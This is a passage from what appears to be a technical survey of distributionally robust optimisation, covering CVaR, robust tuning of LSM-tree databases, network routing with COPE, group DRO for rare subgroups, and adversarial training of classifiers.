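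A has the best average when the fraction is above 25%, C when it is between 20% and 25%, and B when it is below 20%. When the fraction is 10% or less, it contains only adverse cases, so the rule is the same as maximin.

CVaR is also a worst-case average over a set of distributions. Averaging over the worst quarter of cases gives the same result as finding the worst average when any condition could be up to four times as likely as assumed. Kuhn and colleagues describe a more general result from finance about coherent risk measures. These are ways of scoring risk that meet a few conditions, such as that the risk of two investments combined can't exceed the sum of their separate risks. With one further technical condition, every such measure equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. An operator who trusts its probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes can therefore make the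 same choices as one who doesn't trust them.

That equivalence has a practical drawback, because CVaR relies on the nominal distribution for how common the bad cases are, and small fractions leave few records. With 1,000 records and a fraction of 1%, ten records determine the result. Operators can respond by putting an ambiguity set around CVaR itself, as Gotoh and colleagues did for portfolios of 30 industry indices, using 1,082 monthly returns and a fraction of 10%. The sensitivity then depends on the spread within the worst tenth of months. At the same CVaR, both kinds of set they compared reduced the range of losses in the tail, but the total-variation set, whose sensitivity is proportional to that range, reduced it more.

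### Choosing at random

Sometimes an operator can give up less average performance for robustness by choosing between configurations at random. Suppose one configuration completes 90 tasks in the first of two conditions and 20 in the second, another completes 20 and 90, and a third completes 50 in both. The third is the maximin choice, but an operator that tosses a coin between the first two completes 55 tasks on average in either condition. If the first condition has a probability of 0.7, the best single configuration averages 69 tasks. The third configuration therefore gives up 19 tasks on average, while the coin toss gives up 14 and has a higher worst-case average.

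Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, developed a way to find such mixtures when the operator must learn the table's figures from noisy tests. Their algorithm plays the same kind of repeated game as Agarwal and Zhang's, but it uses optimistic estimates of performance and tests each choice in the condition where its performance is least certain. They applied the method to planning paths for autonomous vehicles and found that the best fixed choices could be too conservative.

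Randomising among A, B and C doesn't help, because all three do worst in adverse conditions, where no mixture of them completes more than B's 45 tasks. Randomising also helps only if the opponent doesn't see which option was drawn. An attacker who can test a safety filter before attacking would find out which version is running.

### What the operator still has to decide

Each of these methods has a number that the operator must set. The table gives the values at which the choice changes in the running example.

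| Number to set | A to C | C to B |
|---|---|---|
| Radius in total variation | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Weight on the worst case | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Fraction of worst cases in CVaR | 25% | 20% |
| Weight θ on a total-variation set of radius 0.5 | 0.60 | Never |

At the switch from A to C, the worst distribution gives adverse conditions a probability of exactly 0.4 in all four rows. Whichever method the operator uses, it is therefore deciding whether to act as if adverse conditions were four times as common as it estimates. At the switch from C to B, the probability of adverse conditions ranges from 0.5 for CVaR to 0.68 for the weighted score. It varies because C's lead over B is much larger in expected conditions than in shifted ones, and the methods reduce the probabilities of these two conditions in different proportions.

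An operator that has kept its old forecasts can answer the factual part of that question by checking how often adverse conditions turned out to be four times as common as predicted. The rest depends on what the operator values, so more data will not answer it. Two operators could agree that the probability of adverse conditions is most likely 0.1 but might be 0.4, and still disagree about whether A's average performance justifies its bad weeks.

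Choosing the number by cross-validation still involves this judgement, because somebody has decided to score the candidates by their average loss on past records. That score gives no credit for lower variance or for protection against a distribution shift. In the portfolio problem, using it led to no protection, even though a large reduction in variance was available for almost no loss in average performance. Choosing a 95% coverage level involves a similar judgement, since nothing in the operator's problem makes 95% better than 80%.

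Tsang and Shehadeh observe that researchers define "conservative" differently, some by the size of the ambiguity set and others by the computed worst-case loss. The word can be misleading, as the retailer's orders of 18 and 44 show, because each guards against a different error.

People may find it easier to agree on how much average performance to give up than on a radius. An operator willing to give up 5 tasks per 100 can't use C for everything, but it could send two thirds of its tasks to C and the rest to A. It would then complete an average of 74 tasks per 100 under the nominal distribution and 30 in adverse conditions, compared with 20 in adverse conditions for A alone. Customers who depend on the system in bad weeks may value those 10 extra tasks far more than the 5 lost on average, though the operator's shareholders may disagree.

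## Tuning a database for an uncertain workload

Databases are a good place to test robust methods because researchers can run the same queries on several configurations and time the results. *Endure* (Huynh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) presents a tuning method of the same name that uses DRO with a KL ball to configure one common kind of storage system.

### The settings and the workload

The system is a log-structured merge tree, or LSM tree. RocksDB, LevelDB and Apache Cassandra all use one. New data goes into a buffer in memory. When the buffer is full, the tree sorts the data and writes it to disk as a "run". The tree arranges the runs in levels, each several times larger than the one before, and merges a full level into the next. To find an entry, the tree checks the buffer and then each level in turn.

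The size ratio sets how many times larger each level is than the one before. A high ratio means fewer levels to search, but each merge rewrites more data. The administrator also divides memory between the buffer and the Bloom filters, which are compact summaries that let the tree skip most runs that don't contain the requested entry. A filter with too little memory produces more false positives, and each one causes an unnecessary disk access.

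The last setting is the merging policy. Under levelling, the tree merges each new run into its level immediately, so a read has only one run per level to search. Under tiering, it lets several runs accumulate before merging them, so writes take less work and reads take more.

Changing these settings on a running database means moving memory between components and possibly reshaping the tree. Huynh and colleagues consider it infeasible to do this continually.

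They describe a workload by the shares of four query types: lookups that find nothing, lookups that find an entry, range queries (which fetch all the entries between two keys) and writes. The expected workload is the nominal distribution. In one of their examples, the administrator expects 40% lookups, 6% range queries and 54% writes. When the mix shifts to 4% lookups, 41% range queries and 55% writes, the database needs about twice as many disk accesses per query as it would with settings chosen for the new mix.

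### From query costs to a robust tuning

Endure's cost model estimates how many disk accesses each query type needs under a given configuration. The expected cost is the average over the four types, weighted by their shares of the workload.

Suppose the administrator expects 33% of each kind of read and 1% writes. The configuration with the lowest expected cost, called the nominal tuning, uses levelling with a size ratio of 47. One of Endure's robust tunings for the same forecast uses levelling with a ratio of about 11. For 10 million entries of 1 KB each, and if the disk reads and writes equally fast, the model gives roughly these costs:

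| Disk accesses per query | Ratio 47 | Ratio 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup that finds nothing | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lookup that finds an entry | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short range query | 2 | 3 |
| Write | 23 | 7 |
| Average with 1% writes, as expected | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Average with 19% writes | 5.2 | 2.5 |

With a ratio of 47, the data fits in two levels instead of three, which saves one disk access per range query. But merges into such large levels rewrite a lot of data, so each write requires about three times as much disk I/O. If the reads stay equally divided, the robust tuning requires less I/O overall once writes exceed about 3% of queries.

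Endure minimises the worst expected cost over all workloads within a KL radius ρ of the expected one. It searches over the database settings and the variables of the KL dual together. The theory behind this method requires convex costs, but the cost of range queries under tiering is not convex in the size ratio. Huynh and colleagues say the cost still changes smoothly enough for their software to find the best solution. The search takes less than a second.

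How much protection a given radius provides depends on the forecast. If the expected share of writes is 1%, a radius of 0.2 allows it to rise to about 12%, and a radius of 2 allows about 58%. If the expected workload is 25% of each type, a radius of 0.2 allows any one type to reach 55%, and a radius of 1.39 includes every possible workload. Because a KL ball excludes any query type with an expected share of zero, the researchers gave every type at least 1% in their tests.

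### Why the worst-case method won on average

Huynh and colleagues first tested Endure with the cost model alone. They used 15 expected workloads, one with equal shares of the four query types and 14 in which one, two or three types dominated. For each, they computed the nominal tuning and robust tunings at 15 radii. They compared these tunings on 10,000 test workloads, making over 2 million comparisons. They created each test workload by drawing a number between 0 and 10,000 for each query type and converting the four numbers into shares.

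Robust tuning with a radius of at least 0.5 increased throughput (queries completed per second) by over 95% on average for the unbalanced expected workloads, but reduced it by about 5% for the workload with equal shares.

The method designed for the worst case won on average because the test workloads came from a different source than the expected workload. The average test workload had 25% of each query type, whatever the administrator had expected, so a tuning for 97% range queries was fitted to the wrong distribution. This result is consistent with Lam's proof that robust methods can gain little on average when the data is plentiful and the test comes from the same source.

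In the cost model, cost is a weighted sum of the shares, so a configuration's average cost over many workloads equals its cost on the average workload. Apart from sampling error, the nominal tuning for equal shares therefore has the lowest average cost on this test. Robust tuning helped because it moved the other configurations towards one that handles all four types reasonably well. When the administrator already expected equal shares, the forecast was right on average, and robust tuning only made the configuration more cautious.

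The gain therefore depends on how wrong the forecasts are. An administrator whose forecasts are usually close would gain much less, or lose a little.

Averaging percentage gains also makes the result look larger. If one tuning is twice as fast on half the workloads and half as fast on the rest, its gains are +100% and −50%, which average +25%, although neither tuning is better overall. Counting wins avoids this problem, and robust tuning won more than 80% of a larger set of about 8.6 million comparisons.

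### Tests on RocksDB

The cost model could be wrong, so Huynh and colleagues also ran the tunings on RocksDB. They loaded 10 million entries and sent queries in six sessions, most of them dominated by one kind. Each workload within a session had 200,000 queries. They turned off the cache to count disk accesses accurately.

They describe three of these experiments in detail. The table gives throughput in queries per second.

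| Expected workload | Actual workload | KL divergence | Nominal tuning | Robust tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% of each kind of read, 1% writes | 19% writes | 0.39 | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| 49% lookups that find nothing, 49% writes | Reads only | 2.31 | 2,600 | 5,700 |
| 33% of each kind of read, 1% writes | Reads only | 0.06 | 10,100 | 8,200 |

The researchers highlight a 2.4-times speed-up from the first experiment, in which the nominal tuning had long stalls while it merged its very large levels. In the third experiment, the workload stayed close to the forecast, and robust tuning reduced throughput by 19%.

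Robust tuning was faster for ten of the 15 expected workloads, about equal for three and roughly 10% slower for two. The median gain was about 20%, much less than the largest gains.

Seven of the nominal tunings already used levelling with a size ratio between 5 and 6, and robust tuning changed their throughput by at most 10%. The other eight used tiering or a ratio of at least 47, and they gained between 20% and 150%. Every robust tuning used levelling with a ratio between 2.8 and 11. So much of the benefit seems to come from avoiding extreme settings, and an administrator might get some of it from a moderate default.

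*Towards flexibility and robustness of LSM trees* (Huynh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) added a default RocksDB configuration to the comparison. In a read-only test, the default sometimes beat tunings designed around an expected workload with many writes, because it gave more memory to the Bloom filters. But it slowed down considerably when the workload included more writes, so a fixed default was not a full substitute for tuning.

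Endure also had an advantage in the RocksDB tests. In the first two experiments in the table, the radius matched the divergence of the workload that arrived, and the results for all 15 workloads used an "optimally selected" radius, whereas an administrator has to choose the radius beforehand. The tests with the cost model are more reassuring on this point, because the average gain was large at every radius from 0.5 up.

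### A radius from past workloads

Huynh and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the radius from past workloads. One is to average the recorded workloads and take the largest KL divergence of any of them from that average. The other, which they offer as a rule of thumb, is the largest KL divergence between any two recorded workloads.

The two methods can give very different radii. Suppose a database receives 1% writes by day and 50% at night, with the same number of queries in each period. The average is 25.5% writes. The day's divergence from the average is about 0.25 and the night's is about 0.14, so the first method gives a radius of 0.25. The night's divergence from the day is about 1.61, so the rule of thumb gives a radius more than six times as large.

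The administrator has to choose the radius to suit the expected workload. The smaller radius includes both periods if she uses the average as the expected workload, but if she uses the daytime workload, she needs the larger radius to include the night.

Both methods depend on the most extreme period on record. A radius based on statistical coverage shrinks as records accumulate, but if the expected workload doesn't change, the radius from either of these methods can only stay the same or grow. One strange hour, perhaps caused by a faulty program, can determine the radius for years. Neither method accounts for a new customer who sends a kind of workload that isn't in the logs.

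Shorter periods also lead to a larger radius, because shares measured every minute vary more than shares measured every day. This extra variation may not matter if the administrator only cares about the total number of disk accesses. In the cost model, alternating between 1% and 50% writes takes the same total number of accesses as a steady 25.5%. But the variation matters if users are waiting for answers during the slow minutes. The administrator should therefore measure workloads over the period for which she needs good performance.

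An administrator without logs can estimate a range for each query type, sample workloads from those ranges and compute the radius from the sample. She can also set the radius to the divergence between a normal workload and an unlikely one that the database should withstand. This method is probably the easiest to explain to colleagues, because they can discuss whether the unlikely workload is believable.

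### Flexible designs and better cost models

Huynh and colleagues tested whether a more adaptable tree would make robust tuning unnecessary. They used a design called K-LSM, which lets the administrator set a separate limit on the number of runs in each level. Levelling and tiering are special cases of it. When the workload matched the forecast, K-LSM performed at least as well as the simpler designs. As the workload moved away from the forecast, K-LSM needed more and more disk accesses, while a simple tree with a robust tuning stayed fairly steady.

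They conclude that flexibility alone does not make a design robust. This makes sense, because extra settings allow a closer fit to the forecast, including its errors. But they compared a flexible design tuned for one workload with a simple design tuned for many. The best robust tuning of K-LSM would have a worst case no worse than that of levelling or tiering, since K-LSM includes both. In practice, their software became unstable with so many settings and found poor solutions. One design they tested was also an exception to their conclusion. It uses tiering everywhere except the last level, and it held up well when tuned for a read-heavy workload.

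Endure's ambiguity set allows for errors in the query shares but treats the cost of each query as known, so it does not cover errors in the cost model. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CAMAL*, found that the usual cost model ignores processor time and predicts range queries poorly. They instead trained a machine-learning model on measured running times, choosing new configurations to test as they went. This reduced average latency (the time a query takes) by 16% to 18% compared with tuning by the cost model, but required about an hour and a half of measurements.

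CAMAL also did better than Endure when the workload was moderately uncertain, even though it didn't account for uncertainty. Yu and colleagues explain that CAMAL's tunings were already so much better that small changes in the workload didn't cancel the advantage. If an administrator has a moderately good forecast, correcting the cost model may therefore help more than guarding against errors in the forecast.

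They also made a version for uncertain workloads, which samples workloads within the KL radius and picks the configuration with the lowest average latency. This version keeps Endure's ambiguity set but in effect replaces its worst-case rule with the expected-value rule, with probability spread over the whole set.

### Adapting instead of guarding

Newer systems try to avoid the choice by changing the tree while the database is running. *CAMAL* has a dynamic mode that checks the workload every 10,000 operations and adjusts the settings if the share of any query type has moved by more than ten percentage points. It changes the tree only during merges that would have happened anyway, which keeps the overhead small. The 2025 survey *Rethinking LSM-tree based Key-Value Stores* describes RusKey, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust the merging policy and needs no forecast. These systems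 weaken the claim that tunings cannot change during operation, although a sudden spike can still pass before the tree adapts.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *The Value of Adaptivity in LSM Bloom-Filter Tuning*, examine how much continual adjustment helps. They consider only the division of memory among Bloom filters, which the tree rebuilds at every merge. The best number of bits per entry depends on the logarithm of how often the tree searches a run, so moderate errors in estimating this frequency add few wasted reads. If the administrator overestimates it by a factor of two for half the data and gets the rest right, wasted reads increase by only about 6%.

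They then used traffic records from three groups of Twitter's cache servers. In one group, adjusting the filters only at merges captured 96% to 99% of the benefit of continual adjustment. In another, the value of continual adjustment depended on how much the traffic changed between merges. In the third, the traffic could change so much that an outdated division of bits did worse than giving every entry the same number. An equal division is therefore a sensible fallback when forecasts quickly become useless.

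Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's formula for the value of adjustment failed the test they had set in advance. Its average error was 0.23, above their limit of 0.15, on a scale where 1 is the full benefit of adapting. The formula was accurate when traffic changed little. They also compared adjustment at merges with an ideal system that always knows the current traffic, so a real system would gain less from continual adjustment than they calculated.

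### Capping the penalty in network routing

Endure optimises the worst case within a radius and accepts any resulting loss of performance under the expected workload. An operator can instead optimise for expected conditions while limiting how bad the worst case can be, as in the earlier example of a contractual minimum. *COPE* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2006) does this for internet traffic. The configuration is a routing, which specifies what share of the traffic between any two points each link in the network carries. The uncertain condition is how much traffic each pair of points will send.

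They measured performance by the load on the busiest link as a share of its capacity. Dividing this by the lowest load that any routing could achieve for the same traffic gives a performance ratio, which expresses regret as a ratio. A ratio of 2 means the busiest link carries twice the load it needs to.

Oblivious routing, an existing method, minimises the largest ratio over all possible traffic. It guaranteed a ratio of about 2 in the networks studied. Other methods choose the best routing for recent traffic, which usually works well but can fail badly when traffic changes suddenly. COPE predicts that traffic will be a mixture of the patterns recorded on recent days. It then finds the routing that minimises the largest ratio over those mixtures, subject to a cap on the ratio for all possible traffic.

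On a month of records from a large American internet provider, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Typical hour | Worst hour |
|---|---|---|
| Based on recent traffic | Below 1.2 about half the time | Above 3.5, and above 8 for one version |
| Oblivious routing | Above 1.5 almost always | About 2.04 |
| COPE, with a cap of 2.5 | About 6% above the best method based on recent traffic | Lower than oblivious routing |

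COPE did better than oblivious routing even in the worst hour on record, although its guarantee was weaker (2.5 compared with 2.045). This is possible because oblivious routing also protects against traffic patterns that never appeared in the records. Such patterns could still appear after the month the records cover, and COPE's ratio could then be higher.

The protection mattered in simulations of Abilene, a network that connected American universities. During a traffic spike on 23 March 2004, routing based on recent traffic would have sent one link more than 2.4 times its capacity, while the best routing would have kept every link below half its capacity. On an ordinary day, oblivious routing put about 30% more load than necessary on the busiest link, while COPE put at most 5% more. The simulations assumed users would send the same traffic however congested the network was.

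Wang and colleagues also found that slightly weakening the guarantee improved ordinary performance. For the American provider, raising the cap from 2.05 to 2.2 reduced the median ratio by 23%. On Abilene, raising it from 1.85 to 2.0 reduced the median by 18%. The lowest possible cap rules out almost all routings except those designed for the most extreme traffic. Raising it a little allows routings that suit ordinary traffic much better.

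A cap, like a limit on the average performance given up, may be easier to agree on than a radius, because a network operator can ask how overloaded a link may become before customers notice. However, the cap has to apply to some set of conditions. Wang and colleagues could include all possible traffic because some routing achieved a ratio of about 2 across all of it. In the running example, no option would meet a cap of 5 tasks on regret. With a cap of 20, the operator would have to install C, and with a cap of 25, it could install A, which has the highest average.

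## Training machine-learning models for the worst case

A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable settings, called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps that reduce the loss on a set of examples. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, so a type of example that makes up 1% of the data has little influence on the result.

Training for average performance does most harm to a group that makes up 1% of the data when the model learns a shortcut that works for the other 99%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study such a shortcut. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds were on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird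 on land, so a model could score well on average by using only the background.

### Group DRO as an algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and trained models to have the lowest loss on their worst group. The algorithm plays a repeated game much like the one for minimax regret, but with losses instead of regrets:

1. Give every group the same weight.
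2. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × the model's loss on the example), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each, their weights move from one half each to about 0.29 and 0.71. The model then takes larger steps on examples from the second group until that group's loss falls. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

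Group DRO did little good at first. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were the rare group, networks trained the ordinary way and networks trained with group DRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly. The networks had memorised the training images, including the rare ones, which did not help them classify new photographs of blond men. Because memorisation had brought every group's training loss near zero, group DRO had no worst group to focus on.

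Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. These are the accuracies on new Waterbirds images:

| Training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
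| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found for each | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

A model that cannot fit every training image will get some wrong. Ordinary training concentrates the errors in the smallest group, because a high error rate there raises the average least. This is why the strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy so much under ordinary training. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups.

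The best group DRO result also used a correction for group size. Small groups are easier to memorise, so their training loss understates their loss on new images. The correction adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, that adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the largest group. With C = 4, the correction was too strong, and the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

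On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images. If they are the worst group under both models, and the other groups keep their relative shares, group DRO has the higher average accuracy once waterbirds on land exceed about 12% of the images in deployment. An operator that expects the mix to stay the same would do worse with group DRO, unless errors on rare cases matter more to it than other errors.

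### When reweighting changes nothing

Memorisation is a problem for any method that reweights training examples, because multiplying a loss of zero by any weight still gives zero. In 2019, Byrd and Lipton found experimentally that reweighting had little effect on neural networks unless training also included regularisation. In the simplest case, where a linear model can separate the training examples perfectly, long training with the usual losses leads to the same boundary whatever positive weights the examples have.

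Fixed weights can also fail when the loss is not convex. If the loss is convex, some set of weights always leads ordinary training to the DRO solution, but Sagawa and colleagues give a small non-convex example in which no weights do. The best configuration in their example has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss leads to a configuration with a worst loss of 1.0, whatever the weights. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so weights such as "one over the group's size" are only a rule of thumb.

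Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) identified a problem that unlimited data would not fix in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They proved that DRO with KL or another φ-divergence, which allows individual cases to be reweighted, ranks classifiers by error rate in the same order as ordinary training does.

A classifier's answer is either right, with a loss of 0, or wrong, with a loss of 1, so a shift in the distribution can raise the average loss only by making wrong answers more common. If the distribution can shift within a chi-squared radius of 0.1, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case error rate of 19.5%, and one with a 20% error rate has a worst-case error rate of 32.6%. The worst-case error rate always rises with the ordinary one until it reaches 100%, after which it is the same for all classifiers.

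In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the error rate. Hu and colleagues prove that DRO with such a loss amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers and mislabelled examples. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, DRO can again produce the best classifier for the training distribution. This part of the argument is weaker because real models have limited data and flexibility.

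The theorem does not apply to the choice between A, B and C, which did change with the radius, because the shifts there could only reweight whole columns, each containing both completed and failed tasks. Hu and colleagues propose a similar remedy for classifiers: restricting the allowed shifts. Group DRO does this by allowing only shifts that raise or lower the weight of a whole group at once, so the operator has to know which groups matter.

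### Balancing the groups instead

An operator that knows the groups can also make them the same size before training. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two ways of doing this. One draws examples from small groups more often, and the other removes examples until every group is the size of the smallest. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data kept out of training.

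Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the experiments used CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, and MultiNLI, where the task is to predict whether one sentence contradicts another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
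| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Drawing small groups more often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO clearly outperformed discarding examples on only one dataset, MultiNLI. On the other three, discarding examples did as well, within the margin of error. It also took about 5 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO, and used just 224 images on Waterbirds, 56 from each group.

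Ordinary training reached 85.5% accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group, compared with 63.7% in the earlier study, so much of group DRO's original lead seems to have come from how the researchers tuned the ordinary model. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings without group labels, using average accuracy on the validation data, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding examples. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

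Discarding data from the larger group can improve a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which seems strange. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. If extreme examples are fairly common, the larger group contains more of them, and they push the boundary towards the smaller group, so new members of the smaller group fall on the wrong side. Making the groups equal in size balances their effects on the boundary. Reweighting doesn't, because the extreme examples are still there.

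*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still describes balancing as a simple and effective baseline. But balancing and group DRO both assume that the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods when that distribution changes, for instance when the few waterbirds on land belong to different species than before. Most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. One that had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original CelebA dropped by about 35% when the distribution within the minority group shifted. The paper's method uses an ambiguity set that allows changes within groups as well as between them.

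### Shifts between real places

Researchers know the misleading shortcut in these benchmarks and have labelled the groups, but operators usually lack this information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 22 methods on natural shifts in American census data and traffic records. One task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year in Puerto Rico with a model trained on Californians. They tried 200 combinations of settings for each method on each shift, over 86,000 in total, and chose between them using held-out records from the place that supplied the training data.

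No method consistently performed best. The DRO methods were competitive in three of seven selected settings and did worse in the other four, and their results depended heavily on how the researchers configured them. Balancing methods did not clearly improve on the ordinary model they started from. The two families are hard to compare directly because the DRO methods trained neural networks, while the balancing methods used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and often does better on tabular data.

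*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised in 2025) extended the study to 8 datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods, and again found robust methods no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning affected the results more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

The kind of shift probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of them, over half of the drop came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A ball around the training distribution includes such changes, but DRO optimizes for the most damaging one, which may be unrelated to how Puerto Rico differs from California.

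In that case the researchers could find out what had changed. The largest differences were among educated people in jobs such as management and teaching, where language skills affect pay. The data didn't record how well people spoke English, and adding this information cut the drop in accuracy from about 10 points to 2. It made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota, so the remedy has to suit the particular shift. Collecting 250 records from Puerto Rico also helped, especially when they came from the people for whom the relation had changed most. DRO improved considerably when the researchers tuned it with data from the new place.

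Other results are mixed. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which covers 15 tasks in areas such as finance and health, found almost the same accuracy for DRO, group DRO and ordinary models on some of its shifts. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) introduced a DRO-based training method that had the best results on most of 14 tabular datasets, with the same neural network throughout. The researchers picked datasets with features that suit DRO, such as a strong shift or very unequal classes, so the result shows that the approach can work when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how often those assumptions hold.

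A better ordinary model does not solve the problem either. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports average and worst-group accuracy over five datasets. A plain neural network scored 72.1% on average and 44.7% in the worst group, XGBoost scored 72.9% and 46.0%, and TabICL, a large model pretrained on many tables, scored 73.6% and 47.5%. For all three, worst-group accuracy was at least 26 points below the average.

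The benefit of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) also depends on how far conditions shift. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compared ways of combining several models as a shift grew on a scale from 0 to 1. With no shift, DRO scored 77.5%, one point below ordinary training at 78.5%. At a shift of 0.32, DRO was slightly ahead, by 75.2% to 74.9%. At full shift it led by 69.9% to 67.1%, and its lead never exceeded three points anywhere on the scale.

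*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this pattern. It derives upper limits on a method's excess loss after a shift, and the part due to the shift is more favourable for distributionally robust optimization (DRO) than for ordinary training. However, a smaller upper limit on a method's excess loss doesn't prove that the method will do better on a particular dataset.

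### Small changes to an input

In adversarial training, the opponent changes the input itself and leaves the mix of cases alone. For each training image, the algorithm searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the changed image:

minimise over x: average over examples of [ max over changes δ of size up to ε of ℓ(x, z + δ) ]

Here x is the model, z is the original image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

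Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that this kind of robustness can conflict with ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. They used an artificial two-class problem in which each input contains one strong clue, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak clues, which are mostly noise but lean slightly towards it.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, which is either +1 or −1, and 10,000 independent weak clues, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right class. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can move every clue by up to 0.06, the attacker can change the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is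 then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because moving that clue by 0.06 doesn't change its sign.

No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier has to follow the weak clues in cases where they disagree with the strong one. An attack on the weak clues creates exactly that disagreement, so the classifier follows them to the wrong answer. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is e, its accuracy under attack is at most

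e × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, that is 19%.

They also found that adversarially trained image classifiers had lower ordinary accuracy than standard ones when there was plenty of training data. But this doesn't show that real images have the structure of the artificial problem. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that in several standard image datasets, pictures from different classes are further apart than twice the allowed change. This means a classifier can be both accurate and robust on those pictures, so the conflict must come from the methods people use to find one. Also in 2020, Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy in some problems to limited data, and reduced the loss by adding unlabelled examples.

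I find no contradiction between the two sides.

The theorem concerns what can happen in principle, while the replies address what prevents better results on particular datasets. A classifier that exists but that no current training method can find is of little use to an operator, so the loss of average-case accuracy still matters until those methods improve.

In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed a compromise called probabilistic robustness, which allows a model to fail on a small share ρ of randomly drawn small changes to an input, rather than requiring the right answer after every change. Setting ρ = 0 essentially gives the worst case, and larger values relax the requirement. Because the share is hard to optimise directly, their algorithm uses conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over the worst fraction of changes.

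This removes almost all of the conflict in the artificial problem. If each weak clue moves at random by up to 0.06 in either direction, the movements mostly cancel, and the average typically shifts by about 0.0003. Changing the answer for a typical input would take a shift of 0.03, which is about 87 standard deviations from zero. The classifier that uses the weak clues therefore keeps its 99.9% accuracy and passes the test for almost any ρ above zero. Robey and colleagues also reported that their image classifiers kept nearly all of their ordinary accuracy.

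This suits an operator who worries about camera noise or changes in lighting. It offers little protection against an attacker, who will look for the rare change that works instead of drawing changes at random.

### Choosing the training mix for a language model

Developers train language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and code, and must decide how much of each to use. Group DRO could treat each source as a group, but weights based on loss would favour sources that are hard to predict however good the model is.

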